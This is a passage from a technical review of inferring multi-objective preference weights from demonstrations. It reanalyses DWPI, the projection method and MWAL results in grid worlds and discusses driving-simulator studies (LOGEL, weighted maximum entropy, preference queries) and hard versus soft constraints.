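| KL divergence, extra steps | 89.55% | 99.53% | 96.89% | 99.25% |
| Squared error, perfect | 97.7% | 99.8% | 85.91% | 98.1% |
| Squared error, extra steps | 94.13% | 99.83% | 83.81% | 98.9% |
| Utility, perfect | 60.56% | 98.93% | 90.67% | 82.62% |
| Utility, extra steps | 71.87% | 90.60% | 99.85% | 94.50% |

DWPI performs best in every comparison, but the size of its lead depends on the score. On perfect Traffic demonstrations, its squared error is about 2% of the projection method's, while its utility error is 39% of the projection method's. The utility error matters more to someone who wants an agent to act well on the inferred weights.

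The next table gives mean squared errors, calculated from the weights in the paper, because percentages relative to a weak method don't show how accurate the winner is. It also includes two guesses that ignore the demonstrations. One gives every objective the same weight, and the other always returns the average of the four true weight vectors.

| Estimate | Traffic, perfect | Traffic, extra steps | Items, perfect | Items, extra steps |
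|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWPI | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0039 | 0.0022 |
| Projection method | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| MWAL | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Equal weights | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Average of the true weights | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |

In Traffic, DWPI's error on perfect demonstrations is one-thirteenth of the average guess's, so DWPI clearly learned something from the behaviour. In Item Gathering, the average guess beats DWPI on perfect demonstrations and nearly matches it on the other demonstrations. The average guess has an unfair advantage because it uses the true answers, but DWPI's errors still give no evidence that it can tell the four Item Gathering profiles apart. MWAL does far worse than equal weights in both worlds. The projection method also does far worse than equal weights in Item Gathering when the demonstrations include extra steps.

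### Exchange rates in Traffic

For the other Traffic profiles too, the penalty ratios are less accurate than the squared errors suggest. The table shows DWPI's results on perfect demonstrations, with the penalties for a collision and for a step on the road measured in time steps.

| Profile | Squared error | Collision, true | Collision, inferred | Road step, true | Road step, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
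| Always Safe | 0.0008 | 44 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Always Fast | 0.0009 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Fast and Safe | 0.0002 | 9.4 | 16 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Slow and Safe | 0.0001 | 49 | 25 | 0 | 0.5 |

Some of these figures are sensitive to rounding. A time weight printed as 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so the inferred collision rate for Slow and Safe lies between 19 and 33. The rate for Always Safe lies between about 10 and 13, so rounding can't explain the drop from 44.

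Fast and Safe has a quarter of the squared error of Always Safe, but its error may matter more because it could change which route is better. Under the true weights, the penalties in the 2019 Fast and Safe record add up to 1.25 and those for the long way round to 1.43, so the agent should cross and dodge the cars. Under the inferred weights, the sums are 0.91 and 0.86, which makes the long way round slightly better, though rounding could reverse so small a margin. The estimate from demonstrations with extra steps also favors the long way round, by a similarly small margin.

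### The Cooperative profile and the two sets of true weights

Most of DWPI's squared error in Item Gathering comes from the Cooperative profile, where the inferred weights even reverse the order of the colours.

| Profile | Red: true | Red: perfect | Red: extra steps | Green: true | Green: perfect | Green: extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
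| Cooperative | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Fair | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Generous | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

A Cooperative agent values a red item twice as highly as a green one, but the weights DWPI inferred make red worth only a quarter as much as green. This is probably because a Cooperative agent, which gains the same from a red item whoever collects it, behaves much like a Fair or Generous one. DWPI returned nearly the same weights for all three profiles.

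The demonstrator would do almost as well despite this error while its partner was there to collect the red items. If the partner left and time was short, an agent with the true weights would collect red items first, while one with the inferred weights would leave them until last. The published 85.91% improvement over the projection method is close to the average across the four profiles, but their improvements vary widely, from 52% for Cooperative to more than 99% for Competitive.

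The paper gives two different sets of true weights, and the percentage also depends on which is correct. The published percentages fit the set listed with the results. With the set from the description of the experiment, the average improvement in squared error falls from about 86% to about 68%. For the Generous profile, it falls from 98% to 32%, because that set gives red a weight of 0.00, exactly what the projection method estimated.

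### The 2024 results

In 2024, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on the mixture of optimal and imperfect demonstrations described earlier. DWPI recovered the negative Competitive weight with what they call high accuracy, but the projection method did not recover it and gave indistinguishable results for Cooperative and Fair.

| World | DWPI compared with projection | DWPI compared with MWAL |
|---|---|---|
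| Deep Sea Treasure, accuracy | 20% higher | 42% higher |
| Traffic, error in summed rewards | 94.91% lower | 98.12% lower |
| Item Gathering, error in summed rewards | 75.24% lower | 75% lower |

DWPI's accuracy in Deep Sea Treasure was again 100%. If the differences are percentage points, the projection method scored 80% and MWAL 58%.

These accuracies aren't comparable with those from 2023 because the later test uses all 101 treasure weights from 0.00 to 1.00, half of which lead to the tenth treasure. A learner that recognised only the last three treasures would score 79%. The journal paper confirms that both baselines did well on the two richest treasures and badly in the narrow weight ranges in the middle.

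The errors for the other two worlds are squared, which makes the differences look larger. When the squared error is 75% lower, the typical gap in rewards is about half as large, and when it is 94.91% lower, the gap is a little under a quarter as large. The percentages don't show how large DWPI's remaining gap is, or whether it consists of time steps or collisions.

DWPI was also faster in both papers, but by very different amounts.

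| World | Time saved against projection, 2023 | 2024 | Time saved against MWAL, 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 76.73% | 94.83% | 70.83% | 88.35% |
| Traffic | 15.62% | 88.41% | 16.13% | 68.02% |
| Item Gathering | 30.92% | 81.67% | 29.24% | 49.85% |

In Traffic, DWPI went from 1.2 times as fast as the projection method to 8.6 times as fast. The larger lead may come from how long Lu and colleagues let the baselines run. It doesn't come from leaving out training time, because the 2024 times for DWPI include training both the agent and the inference network.

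The time DWPI saves over repeated searches also depends on the number of demonstrators. Lu and colleagues report that a trained DWPI network needs less than a second for each new demonstrator, so the saving would approach 100% with enough demonstrators but could be small or even negative with only one.

### Were the baselines given a fair chance?

The projection method searches for weights that reproduce a demonstrator's totals, but in 2023 it often ended with weights that produce very different behaviour. For perfect Always Safe demonstrations, it returned 0.14 for time, 0.71 for items, 0.14 for the road, 0.00 for collisions and 0.01 for walls. An agent with those weights ignores collisions and treats a step on the road as no worse than a time step, so it should take the shortest way through the traffic, whereas the demonstrator went all the way round.

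Lu and colleagues gave the methods similar time budgets and stopped the baselines when the gap between the agent's and the demonstrator's totals converged. The gap can converge while still large if the search gets stuck, and this estimate suggests that this happened. Part of DWPI's lead may therefore reflect unfinished baseline searches.

MWAL did even worse, giving time a weight of at least 0.98 in 14 of its 16 estimates for Traffic and Item Gathering. Large step counts are one possible cause, because Lu and colleagues don't mention scaling the reward totals.

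Suppose the search starts from equal weights in Traffic, runs for up to 100 rounds, and its first agent fails to finish. The agent uses all 50 steps and collects nothing, while the Always Safe demonstrator takes 28.6 steps and collects both items. If neither goes on the road or hits a wall, the update multiplies the time weight by 34 and the item weight by 1.4. The rescaled time weight is then 0.89 after a single round. The raw step counts can therefore explain why the time weight becomes so large.

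They don't explain why the time weight stays high. With 0.89 on time, the next agent should rush through the traffic in about 14 steps, faster than the demonstrator. The next update would then shrink the time weight by a factor of 11 and raise the weights on the road and collisions, leaving time at about 0.33 after rescaling. Something else, such as stopping too early or a fault in the implementation, must have gone wrong for MWAL to return 0.99 for the slowest of the four demonstrators.

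The 2024 results also suggest that the 2023 failure was partly due to the implementation. Lu and colleagues give the same update formula in the 2024 paper, but report that MWAL captured the general shape of the true weights in Traffic and did well on Always Safe. Dividing each total by its range before the update, and searching until the behaviour matched, would show how much of the 2023 failure came from the method itself.

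The choice of baselines is also narrow. The 2024 paper compares DWPI with eight other methods conceptually, but tests only two of them in experiments, the projection method and MWAL. Four of the others require the user to answer questions, so they would need a different experiment. Convex hull value iteration would have been a useful comparison in Deep Sea Treasure, where it could return the exact range of weights for a perfect trip. Maximum-entropy inference, which allows for imperfect demonstrators, isn't among the eight.

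### How demanding were the tests?

Deep Sea Treasure has no chance events, so perfect demonstrators produce only ten different trips. DWPI's training examples cover the same 101 weights as the 2024 test, so they already include all ten. A lookup table with ten rows would score 100% on perfect trips too. The imperfect trips of 2023 were hardly more difficult, because wasting one or two steps doesn't change the treasure's value, and that value is enough to identify the destination. The baselines also had to match the total time, so the same wasted steps could lead them to the wrong weights.

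In Traffic, the one or two extra steps wouldn't make one profile's average look like another's, because the two closest averages among the 2019 profiles were 3.3 steps apart. DWPI's squared error in Traffic was slightly lower with the extra steps than without them.

The 2024 errors were more varied, but they matched those in training. Lu and colleagues attribute the baselines' poor results in Always Fast to the randomness of driving among many cars, and DWPI's success to its training on such demonstrations. That advantage depends on predicting how the demonstrator will err. A network trained on agents that waste time might infer the wrong weights for an agent that misjudges the speed of cars.

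Averaging the rewards of 100 demonstrations also made the task easier. A single run in Traffic may include no collisions by luck, but an average over 100 runs comes close to the demonstrator's true collision rate. Someone inferring a driver's weights from one recorded journey therefore couldn't rely on the published accuracy.

The main limitation is that both papers test only four profiles in each of the two larger worlds. The Traffic profiles produce such different averages that a program could identify them from the number of time steps alone and then look up the weights. The network may have learned something close to this, as the earlier discussion of the training range suggested. A stronger test would draw many weight vectors at random, exclude them and their near neighbours from training, and report the exchange rates along with the errors. It would also repeat the training with different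 random seeds, which Lu and colleagues describe doing only for their comparison of input types.

### Reward totals or visited positions?

That comparison is between DWPI trained on reward totals and DWPI trained on visit counts. The two networks differ only in their input layer, and Lu and colleagues ran each with five random seeds.

- In Deep Sea Treasure, reward totals gave the more accurate estimates.
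- In Traffic, visited positions did better, although their results varied slightly more. One run with reward totals was an outlier, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the randomness of the world.
- In Item Gathering, the two versions did about equally well.

According to the paper's discussion, reward totals were more effective in all three worlds, but this contradicts the detailed results for Traffic and Item Gathering. The detailed results are more trustworthy because they describe each world separately and mention the outlier.

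They also make sense in Traffic, where the agent chooses its route but the number of collisions depends partly on where the cars happen to be. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that positions are more reliable when the same preferences can lead to very different rewards. In Deep Sea Treasure, the reward totals already identify the destination, so positions add little.

The tie in Item Gathering is harder to explain. The items appear in random cells in each episode, so a count of visited positions doesn't record which colours the agent collected. If this count is nearly as good as the reward totals, the network may rely on side effects of the profile, such as longer episodes when the agent competes for red items. The score could also be too lenient, since quite different weights can lead to similar rewards in this world. Repeating the comparison with randomly chosen colour weights would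 help decide between these explanations, because side effects that separate four profiles are unlikely to reveal the exact weight on each colour.

### Replications and later uses

No other research group appears to have published a replication of the Traffic or Item Gathering inference experiments. Another group could use the released code to rerun them with new profiles and better-tuned baselines.

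In *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Residential Energy Management* (2024), DWPI's developers Lu, Mannion and Mason apply the method to a model of household energy use, where customers have to balance objectives such as cost and comfort. This problem is more practical, but it is a different world, so the study doesn't retest the Traffic or Item Gathering results.

In 2023, Lu also outlined a new use for Item Gathering, in which two learning agents would each have their own weights for the three colours. One experiment would pair two ordinary agents, and another would pair an ordinary agent with one that could infer its opponent's weights. Lu planned the same comparison in a hunting game, where two predators count as cooperating if they are within three cells of each other when they catch the prey. These experiments would score an inference by whether it helps the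 agent that makes it. Mistaking a Cooperative opponent for a Generous one could then matter a great deal, because the agent might expect its opponent to leave the red items alone even when nobody else was going to collect them.

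## What do richer driving simulators add?

In the grid worlds, an agent moves one cell at a time, every collision counts the same whatever the speed, and the learner only sees agents that have finished training. Three driving simulators each change some of these conditions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, to infer weights from a car that was still learning to join a busy road. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Jaillet, 2022) used a simulated motorway where the right speed depends on whether a police car is near. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) used a simulator called Driver to learn from choices between two short drives.

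| | Traffic | SUMO crossroads | Police-car motorway | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | One cell per step | Continuous; the agent gives high-level commands and SUMO moves the car | Three lanes, variable speed, no chance events | Continuous position, speed and heading |
| Other traffic | Cars on one road | Vehicles on a road with priority | Cars and motorcycles at one common speed, some of them police | One car that cuts in |
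| Objectives | Time, items, road, collisions, walls | Time, jerk, low speed, crashes | High speed, except near police | Lane keeping, speed, heading, distance from the other car |
| Evidence | Summed rewards of trained agents | Recorded runs of an agent in training | Recorded runs of 32 steps | Choices between drives, sometimes after a demonstration |
| Source of the true weights | Four hand-set profiles | One hand-set profile | A hand-written rule | Random weights for simulated users; unknown for participants |

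### Why continuous motion can reveal more

An optimal agent in a grid has few alternatives, so a wide range of weights can lead to the same route. A driver who can choose any speed has far more alternatives, and her choice can reveal an exchange rate exactly. Suppose she has to cover a distance $D$ at a constant speed $v$, and her probability of crashing is $kv^2$. Her total penalty is

$$w_{\text{time}}\frac{D}{v}+w_{\text{crash}}\,k v^2$$

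and setting its derivative to zero gives the exchange rate at which her speed is the best one:

$$\frac{w_{\text{crash}}}{w_{\text{time}}}=\frac{D}{2kv^3}$$

If the road is 1,000 metres long and the risk of a crash at 10 metres per second is one in 10,000, a driver who chooses that speed treats a crash as equivalent to 500,000 seconds of travel time. A driver who chooses 20 metres per second treats it as equivalent to 62,500 seconds. Every speed in between corresponds to a different exchange rate between crashes and time.

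Inferring the exchange rate precisely requires knowing how risk grows with speed. If the true risk is twice what the observer believes, the inferred rate will be twice the correct value. A simulator can supply this relationship, but on a real road the observer has to estimate it. A driver already at the car's top speed gives only a bound on the rate, since she might have gone faster if the car allowed it.

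### Weights from a driver who is still learning

A well-trained agent in Traffic stays away from the cars, so its detours reveal little about the collision weight. During training, an agent hits things and then changes its behaviour. Ramponi and colleagues infer the weights from these changes. They give the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert would avoid.

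Their method, LOGEL, assumes that the trainee improves by small steps in the direction that raises its utility fastest:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta}_{t+1}=\boldsymbol{\theta}_t+\alpha_t\,G_t\,\mathbf{w}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}_t$ is the list of numbers that define the trainee's policy after $t$ updates, and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. The matrix $G_t$ shows how much each objective's expected total would change if any one of those numbers rose slightly. The observer looks for the weights whose predicted updates are closest to the actual ones.

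For example, suppose a trainee driver can adjust two habits. Raising the first by one unit makes her wait for larger gaps, which adds 2 time steps and avoids 0.1 crashes. Raising the second makes her approach more slowly, which adds 4 time steps and avoids 0.05 crashes. If she raises the first habit by 0.079 and the second by 0.0095, with a step size of 1, then

$$-2\,w_{\text{time}}+0.1\,w_{\text{crash}}=0.079$$

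$$-4\,w_{\text{time}}+0.05\,w_{\text{crash}}=0.0095$$

The only solution is a weight of 0.01 on time and 0.99 on crashes. If the observer doesn't know the step size, both weights could be larger or smaller by the same factor, but a crash still counts as much as 99 time steps. One update gives two equations, whereas optimal choices among a few fixed routes give only inequalities, however many choices the observer sees. The method no longer works once the trainee reaches its best policy, because the updates stop.

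In practice, the observer sees recorded runs but not the policy's parameters. LOGEL first fits a policy to the runs recorded after each update by imitating the trainee's choices, and estimates $G_t$ from the runs. It then alternates between estimating the step sizes and the weights until both settle.

Ramponi and colleagues first tried this in a grid with five regions, whose weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When they gave the observer the trainee's true policy numbers, it could recover the weights from a single update, provided there were enough runs to estimate $G_t$ accurately. With noisier estimates, it needed several updates. The method also recovered the weights of trainees that didn't follow the assumed rule, including one that used Q-learning. Källström and Heintz trained their Traffic agent with a form of Q-learning too, so recordings from its training might reveal the collision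 weight, which isn't apparent from its finished behaviour.

The SUMO experiment is a harder test, which Ramponi and colleagues describe as preliminary. A car has to leave a side road at a crossroads and join a road with priority. It has four objectives:

- Time adds the same amount at every decision.
- Jerk is the absolute rate at which acceleration changes, so it measures how rough the ride is.
- "Harsh slow down" is a yes-or-no event that occurs whenever the speed is below a threshold.
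- A crash is also a yes-or-no event, but it includes breaches of the safety constraints as well as actual crashes.

The car follows a set of rules with adjustable numbers, which Ramponi and colleagues let it update ten times. LOGEL had to imitate these rules with a simple linear model. The first four columns below show the weights, rescaled to add up to 1, and the last two show the exchange rates they imply.

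| | Time | Jerk | Low speed | Crash | Crash ÷ time | Crash ÷ jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.9980 | 587 | about 3,300 |
| Recovered | 0.0401 | 0.0174 | 0.0000 | 0.9424 | 23.5 | 54 |

Ramponi and colleagues call the recovered weights "quite similar" to the real ones. The objectives are in the right order, the weight that should be zero is zero, and the mean squared error is only 0.0012. But the recovered weights penalize a crash as much as 23.5 time steps, while the real weights penalize it as much as 587, a 25-fold error. The weight of crashes relative to jerk is off by even more, roughly 60-fold.

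An error of this size would change how the car drives. Suppose pulling out now instead of waiting for the next gap saves 10 time steps. Ignoring jerk, a car with the true weights should pull out if the probability of a crash is below 1.7%, while a car with the recovered weights should pull out if that probability is below 43%.

Squared error can't reflect this because almost all the true weight is on crashes. A guess that ignored the recordings and put all the weight on crashes would have a squared error about 700 times smaller than LOGEL's, even though a car with those weights would gain nothing by leaving the side road.

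The choice of units also affects the score. If Ramponi and colleagues had counted time in blocks of 500 steps, the true weights on time and crashes would have been 0.85 and 1.00 before rescaling, and the recovered weights 20 and 0.94. The two sets would then look very different, although they would describe the same two drivers as the original weights.

More data might help, but it would take a lot. LOGEL's theoretical guarantee limits the overall distance between the true and recovered weights, and that limit shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The recovered time weight could be at most 0.0034 to be within a factor of two of the true value, an error of 0.0017. The actual error was 0.0384, about 23 times as large. If it came entirely from having too few runs, reducing it to 0.0017 would take about 500 times as many. Some of the error may instead come from the linear imitation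 of a rule-based driver, which more runs wouldn't correct. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds would help separate the two causes, since a systematic error would appear every time.

### A rule that separate weights can't express

The police-car motorway, which Bui and colleagues took from earlier work by Levine, Popović and Koltun, has three lanes. The car should drive as fast as possible, but within two car lengths of a police vehicle it should avoid going more than twice the speed of the traffic. The learner is given features such as the distance to the nearest police vehicle ahead, in the same lane or another one, and has to work out the rule from recordings.

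Separate weights on speed and police cannot express this rule. Suppose one feature is 1 when the car is going fast and another is 1 when police are near. Going fast then changes the utility by $w_{\text{fast}}$ whether or not police are near, so the car should always speed if this weight is positive and never speed if it is negative.

A third feature that is 1 only when both conditions hold would solve the problem. The car would speed on an empty road and slow down near police if

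$$w_{\text{fast}}>0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{fast}}+w_{\text{both}}<0$$

But someone has to know about the rule to add that feature. This problem doesn't arise in Traffic, because the environment marks each forbidden step on the road as an event and the learner only has to find how much a breach matters. On the motorway, the learner also has to discover what counts as a breach.

Bui and colleagues compared four learners. One was the ordinary maximum-entropy method, which assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of features. Another used a Gaussian process, which can represent curved and conditional relationships between features and rewards. The other two were new versions of these methods for drivers who are more consistent in some places than in others.

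The ordinary maximum-entropy model uses one number, $\beta$, for the driver's consistency everywhere. The weighted version replaces it with a function $\mu(s)$ that can differ between situations:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\mu(s)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\mu(s)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A small $\mu$ makes the driver nearly always choose the best action, and a large one makes her choices nearly random. If one of two actions is better by 1, for example, she takes it 99% of the time when $\mu$ is 0.2, but only 62% of the time when $\mu$ is 2. The learner fits the reward first, then adjusts the reward and $\mu$ together.

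Bui and colleagues gave each learner between 4 and 128 recorded runs and repeated every test eight times with different random surroundings. They scored each learned policy by how much value it lost under the true reward. On the motorways used for training, the weighted versions consistently did better than the ordinary ones, especially with few recordings. On new motorways, the weighted versions did modestly better when the learners received distances in discrete categories, but all four methods performed about equally well when the distances were continuous.

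The weighted maximum-entropy method also did better overall than the ordinary Gaussian process, although it still assumed that the reward was a weighted sum. This is an impressive result for reproducing the driving, but it is weaker evidence about what the driver wants, because most of the advantage disappeared on new motorways, where a better account of her priorities should also help. The extra function may have made up for the wrong form of reward by describing where her choices departed from it.

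Letting consistency vary also makes the weights harder to identify. When a driver chooses between two routes, her choice frequencies depend only on the difference in the routes' utilities divided by $\mu$, so a strong preference with a large $\mu$ produces the same frequencies as a weak preference with a small $\mu$. If $\mu$ can take any value at each fork, two-way choices show which route she prefers but not by how much.

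Three routes at the same fork are more informative because $\mu$ cancels out. The driver from the earlier examples took the short cut on 67% of her journeys, the main road on 20% and the side street on 13%. Whatever $\mu$ is, the short cut's advantage over the main road must be three times the side street's disadvantage:

$$4\,w_{\text{time}}-2\,b=3\,(b-w_{\text{time}})$$

where $b=w_{\text{rules}}+0.05\,w_{\text{collisions}}$ is the penalty for one breach together with its risk. The solution is $b=1.4\,w_{\text{time}}$, which matches her true weights. The exchange rate survives even though the observer doesn't know how consistent she is.

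### Asking which of two drives is better

In Driver, the learner doesn't need a skilled demonstrator. It shows a person two short drives and asks which one she prefers. Bıyık models her answer with the same kind of formula as maximum-entropy inference, but with only two possible runs, $A$ and $B$:

$$P(A\mid\mathbf{w})=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}_A}}{e^{\beta\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}_A}+e^{\beta\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}_B}}$$

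Here $\mathbf{r}_A$ and $\mathbf{r}_B$ are the scores of the two drives. The learner only has to score the two drives shown, not every run the person could have produced.

The basic version of Driver has four features, each averaged over the drive: closeness to a lane centre, departure from a target speed, alignment with the road and closeness to the other car. Suppose the other car cuts in. In drive A, the person's car brakes and stays in its lane, and in drive B it swerves and keeps its speed. The scores below are invented, and the two features that count against a drive have minus signs.

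| | Lane | Speed | Heading | Other car | Utility, cautious weights | Utility, hurried weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A | 0.95 | −0.20 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.190 | 0.045 |
| Drive B | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.97 | −0.25 | 0.111 | 0.118 |

The cautious weights are (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and the hurried ones are (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). With $\beta=10$, a cautious person would choose A 69% of the time and a hurried one 33% of the time. If the learner initially assigned equal probability to both sets of weights and the person chose A, it should give the cautious weights a probability of 68%.

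A single answer therefore carries little information, so the learner has to choose its questions well. Bıyık compared two ways of choosing them. In volume removal, the learner picks the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most remaining probability. This method overrates questions that compare two nearly identical drives. If the drives are identical, either answer has a probability of one half under every set of weights, so it appears to remove half of the total probability. But it removes the same share from every set of weights, so the learner gains no information.

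The alternative is to maximise mutual information, which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's average uncertainty. It is highest for questions the person can answer easily but the learner can't predict. For identical drives, both uncertainties are one bit, so the mutual information is zero. For drives A and B, the learner's uncertainty is about 1.00 bit and the person's averages 0.90, so the mutual information is about 0.10 bits.

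In Bıyık's simulations, questions chosen by mutual information sped up learning in every environment. Participants found those questions easier, and in Driver they reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. They also preferred the behaviour the system learned from those questions. Allowing "about equal" as an answer reduced wrong answers and sped up learning in Driver. Starting from one demonstration also helped, and collecting demonstrations before comparisons was consistently better than collecting them afterwards.

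Bıyık simulated 100 users with different random weights, which is a stronger test than the four profiles per world in Traffic and Item Gathering. However, the simulations measure success by how well the learned weights align with the true ones. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, where 1 is a perfect match. The SUMO estimate would score 0.999 despite the 25-fold error. The problem is less serious with random weights, which are rarely so unequal, but it would still be useful to report exchange rates as well.

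A slider could reveal those rates more directly. In another of Bıyık's methods, the person moves a slider to show how strongly she prefers one drive over another. If she places it without error and not at either end, its position gives an equation between weights instead of an inequality.

### What the person and the simulator call a collision

The collision feature in Driver doesn't count collisions. It measures closeness, using

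$$e^{-7x^2-3y^2}$$

where $x$ is the sideways distance to the other car and $y$ is the distance along the road. The score is 1 when the two positions coincide and falls smoothly as the cars move apart. A car that drives right through the other for a tenth of the run, and stays far away for the rest, has an average of 0.10. A car that follows directly behind at a distance of 0.88 has the same average and never touches anything. The learner would treat the two drives as equally dangerous. An extended version of Driver has ten features, including the closest approach to the other car, which would distinguish them.

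Two of Bıyık's participants show why the definition matters. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The second saw some of the collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable to keep up speed. This participant may have had ordinary priorities but interpreted the events on the screen differently. A learner that infers only weights would give this person a lower weight on avoiding collisions. Bıyık reports that the learned preferences of both participants were more uncertain than those of the others.

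Traffic rules raise a similar problem, since none of the four features represents a speed limit, a red light or a right of way. If a person prefers a slow drive because she thinks the limit is low, the learner can only attribute her choice to those four features, for example by giving the target speed a low weight.

Language can resolve some of this ambiguity. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines physical corrections with language in a driving simulator that contains cones, cars and puddles. Suppose a passenger steers away from a cone and also moves away from a puddle as a result. The correction alone is evidence for a higher weight on both. If she adds "stay clear of the cones", a language model can identify the objective she means, and the learner can apply the correction mainly to that weight. The learner still has to judge from the correction how much the cones matter relative to other objectives,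 because her words don't specify this.

### Realistic motion, unrealistic weights

Accurate vehicle motion doesn't make the weights realistic, because the experimenter still chooses them. In the SUMO experiment, a crash counts as much as 587 time steps. If each step lasted one second, the car would accept a certain crash to avoid a ten-minute delay, or a one-in-587 risk of a crash to save one second, which few drivers would do. In Traffic, the 2019 Always Safe profile gives a collision even less weight, equal to 50 time steps.

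Such weights can still produce careful driving in the simulator. A car that can save at most 10 steps by pulling out early will wait whenever the risk is above 1.7%, which may look prudent at a busy junction. The weights would cause obvious trouble only in a world where the car could avoid longer delays.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox and colleagues, 2021) examines published driving rewards for problems like this. One check finds the crash rate at which a reward function scores driving and not driving equally. Knox and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the rewards. A flawed reward can still test preference inference, since the learner only has to recover whatever weights the demonstrator has. But success with a penalty of 587 steps doesn't show that the learner could recover a realistic one.

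A realistic trade-off between crashes and time would be much harder to recover. Suppose a driver considers a crash as bad as a million seconds of travel. After rescaling, her weight on time would be about 0.000001, and an estimate ten times too large would still match it to four decimal places. Her crashes would also be too rare to observe. If she crashes once in 100,000 journeys and a reckless driver crashes ten times as often, 100 recorded journeys by either of them will almost certainly contain no crashes. Averaged totals like those that DWPI uses would then show no difference in crashes between the two drivers.

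The learner would need evidence that varies on ordinary journeys, such as speed, following distance or the size of the gaps a driver accepts. The closeness feature in Driver is evidence of this kind, but turning a weight on closeness into a weight on crashes requires a model of how often each distance leads to a crash.

A richer simulator also needs a demonstrator that can act on many different weights. An agent like the one Källström and Heintz built for Traffic could be the demonstrator in SUMO or Driver, but training it would show only that it can follow the weights it is given. A test of inference would still need a second program that recovers those weights without being given them.

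## What if preferences are not one fixed weighted sum?

In most of the tests so far, the demonstrator had one fixed weight vector, and the learner was designed to infer one. Real drivers may not fit this description. A driver may refuse to break a rule however much time she would save, or she may prefer a compromise that no weighted sum ranks first. The recordings may also come from several drivers with different priorities, or from one driver whose priorities change. In all these cases, many learners would still return a weight vector without indicating that the model was wrong.

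### A heavy penalty or an absolute rule

Suppose a driver could save time on four journeys by crossing private yards, but keeps to the road every time.

| Journey | Time steps saved by crossing | Rule breaches | Steps saved per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 4 |

If she is trading time against breaches, the fourth journey shows that a breach, including its risk of collision, is at least as bad for her as losing 4 time steps. A penalty of 5 steps per breach fits all four journeys, but so do a penalty of 20 steps and a rule that she never breaks.

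These explanations make different predictions about a journey on which two breaches would save 30 steps. With a penalty of 5 per breach, she would cross, because the 30 steps saved outweigh the total penalty of 10. With a penalty of 20 per breach, or with the absolute rule, she would not. One deliberate crossing would disprove the absolute rule, but a large enough penalty could also explain any number of refusals, so they can't prove it.

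*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) calls the penalty a soft constraint and the absolute rule a hard one. Mistakes can help distinguish them. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\beta=10$, a driver who loses 0.3 in utility by crossing still crosses on 4.7% of journeys. The chance that she never crosses is 38% over 20 journeys, but less than 1% over 100. A long record without crossings therefore rules out a moderate penalty, though not a very large one.

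In the standard layout of Traffic, the Always Safe penalty has the same effect as a ban on stepping on the road. Blocking the way round would distinguish them, because an agent with the 2019 Always Safe weights should then cross, gaining up to 86 at a penalty of 55, while an agent banned from the road would leave the second item. An agent with a road penalty above 35.5 would also leave it, so to tell such a penalty from a ban, the experimenter would have to increase the reward for crossing step by step and see whether the agent ever crosses.

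A rule can also be a limit on the expected total of some quantity, such as breaches, which *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) calls a "soft constraint". Suppose a driver passes two yards on one journey, and crossing either one is a breach. Crossing the first saves 4 steps and crossing the second saves 2. A driver who allows herself one breach per journey crosses only the first yard, and so does a driver who counts each breach as 3 extra steps. If both savings double, the driver with the one-breach limit still crosses only the first yard, but the driver with the 3-step penalty crosses both. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that penalties and constraints carry over differently to new environments.

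The budget also hides how much the driver would like to break the rule. A driver who enjoys cutting across yards and one who merely tolerates it can behave identically if the same limit stops them both. In ordinary maximum-entropy inference, complete knowledge of an agent's choices determines its reward function, apart from potential shaping, a class of changes that leave its behaviour the same. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this is no longer true when a safety limit restrains the agent. The 2022 method for learning budgets avoids part of this problem by assuming a known reward function and only one unknown constraint.

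### Several people in one set of recordings

Suppose half the recordings from Traffic come from an Always Safe agent and half from an Always Fast one. Based on the 2019 averages, the pooled recordings would average 21.4 time steps, 3.0 steps on the road and 1.1 collisions per episode, which matches neither agent's behavior. DWPI averages the demonstrations before inferring anything, so it would infer weights for this pooled behavior rather than for either agent.

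In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues present a method, MOCI, that sorts unlabelled recordings into types while it infers the weights of each type and the prohibitions they all share. The probability of a recorded trip $\tau$ that enters no forbidden cell is

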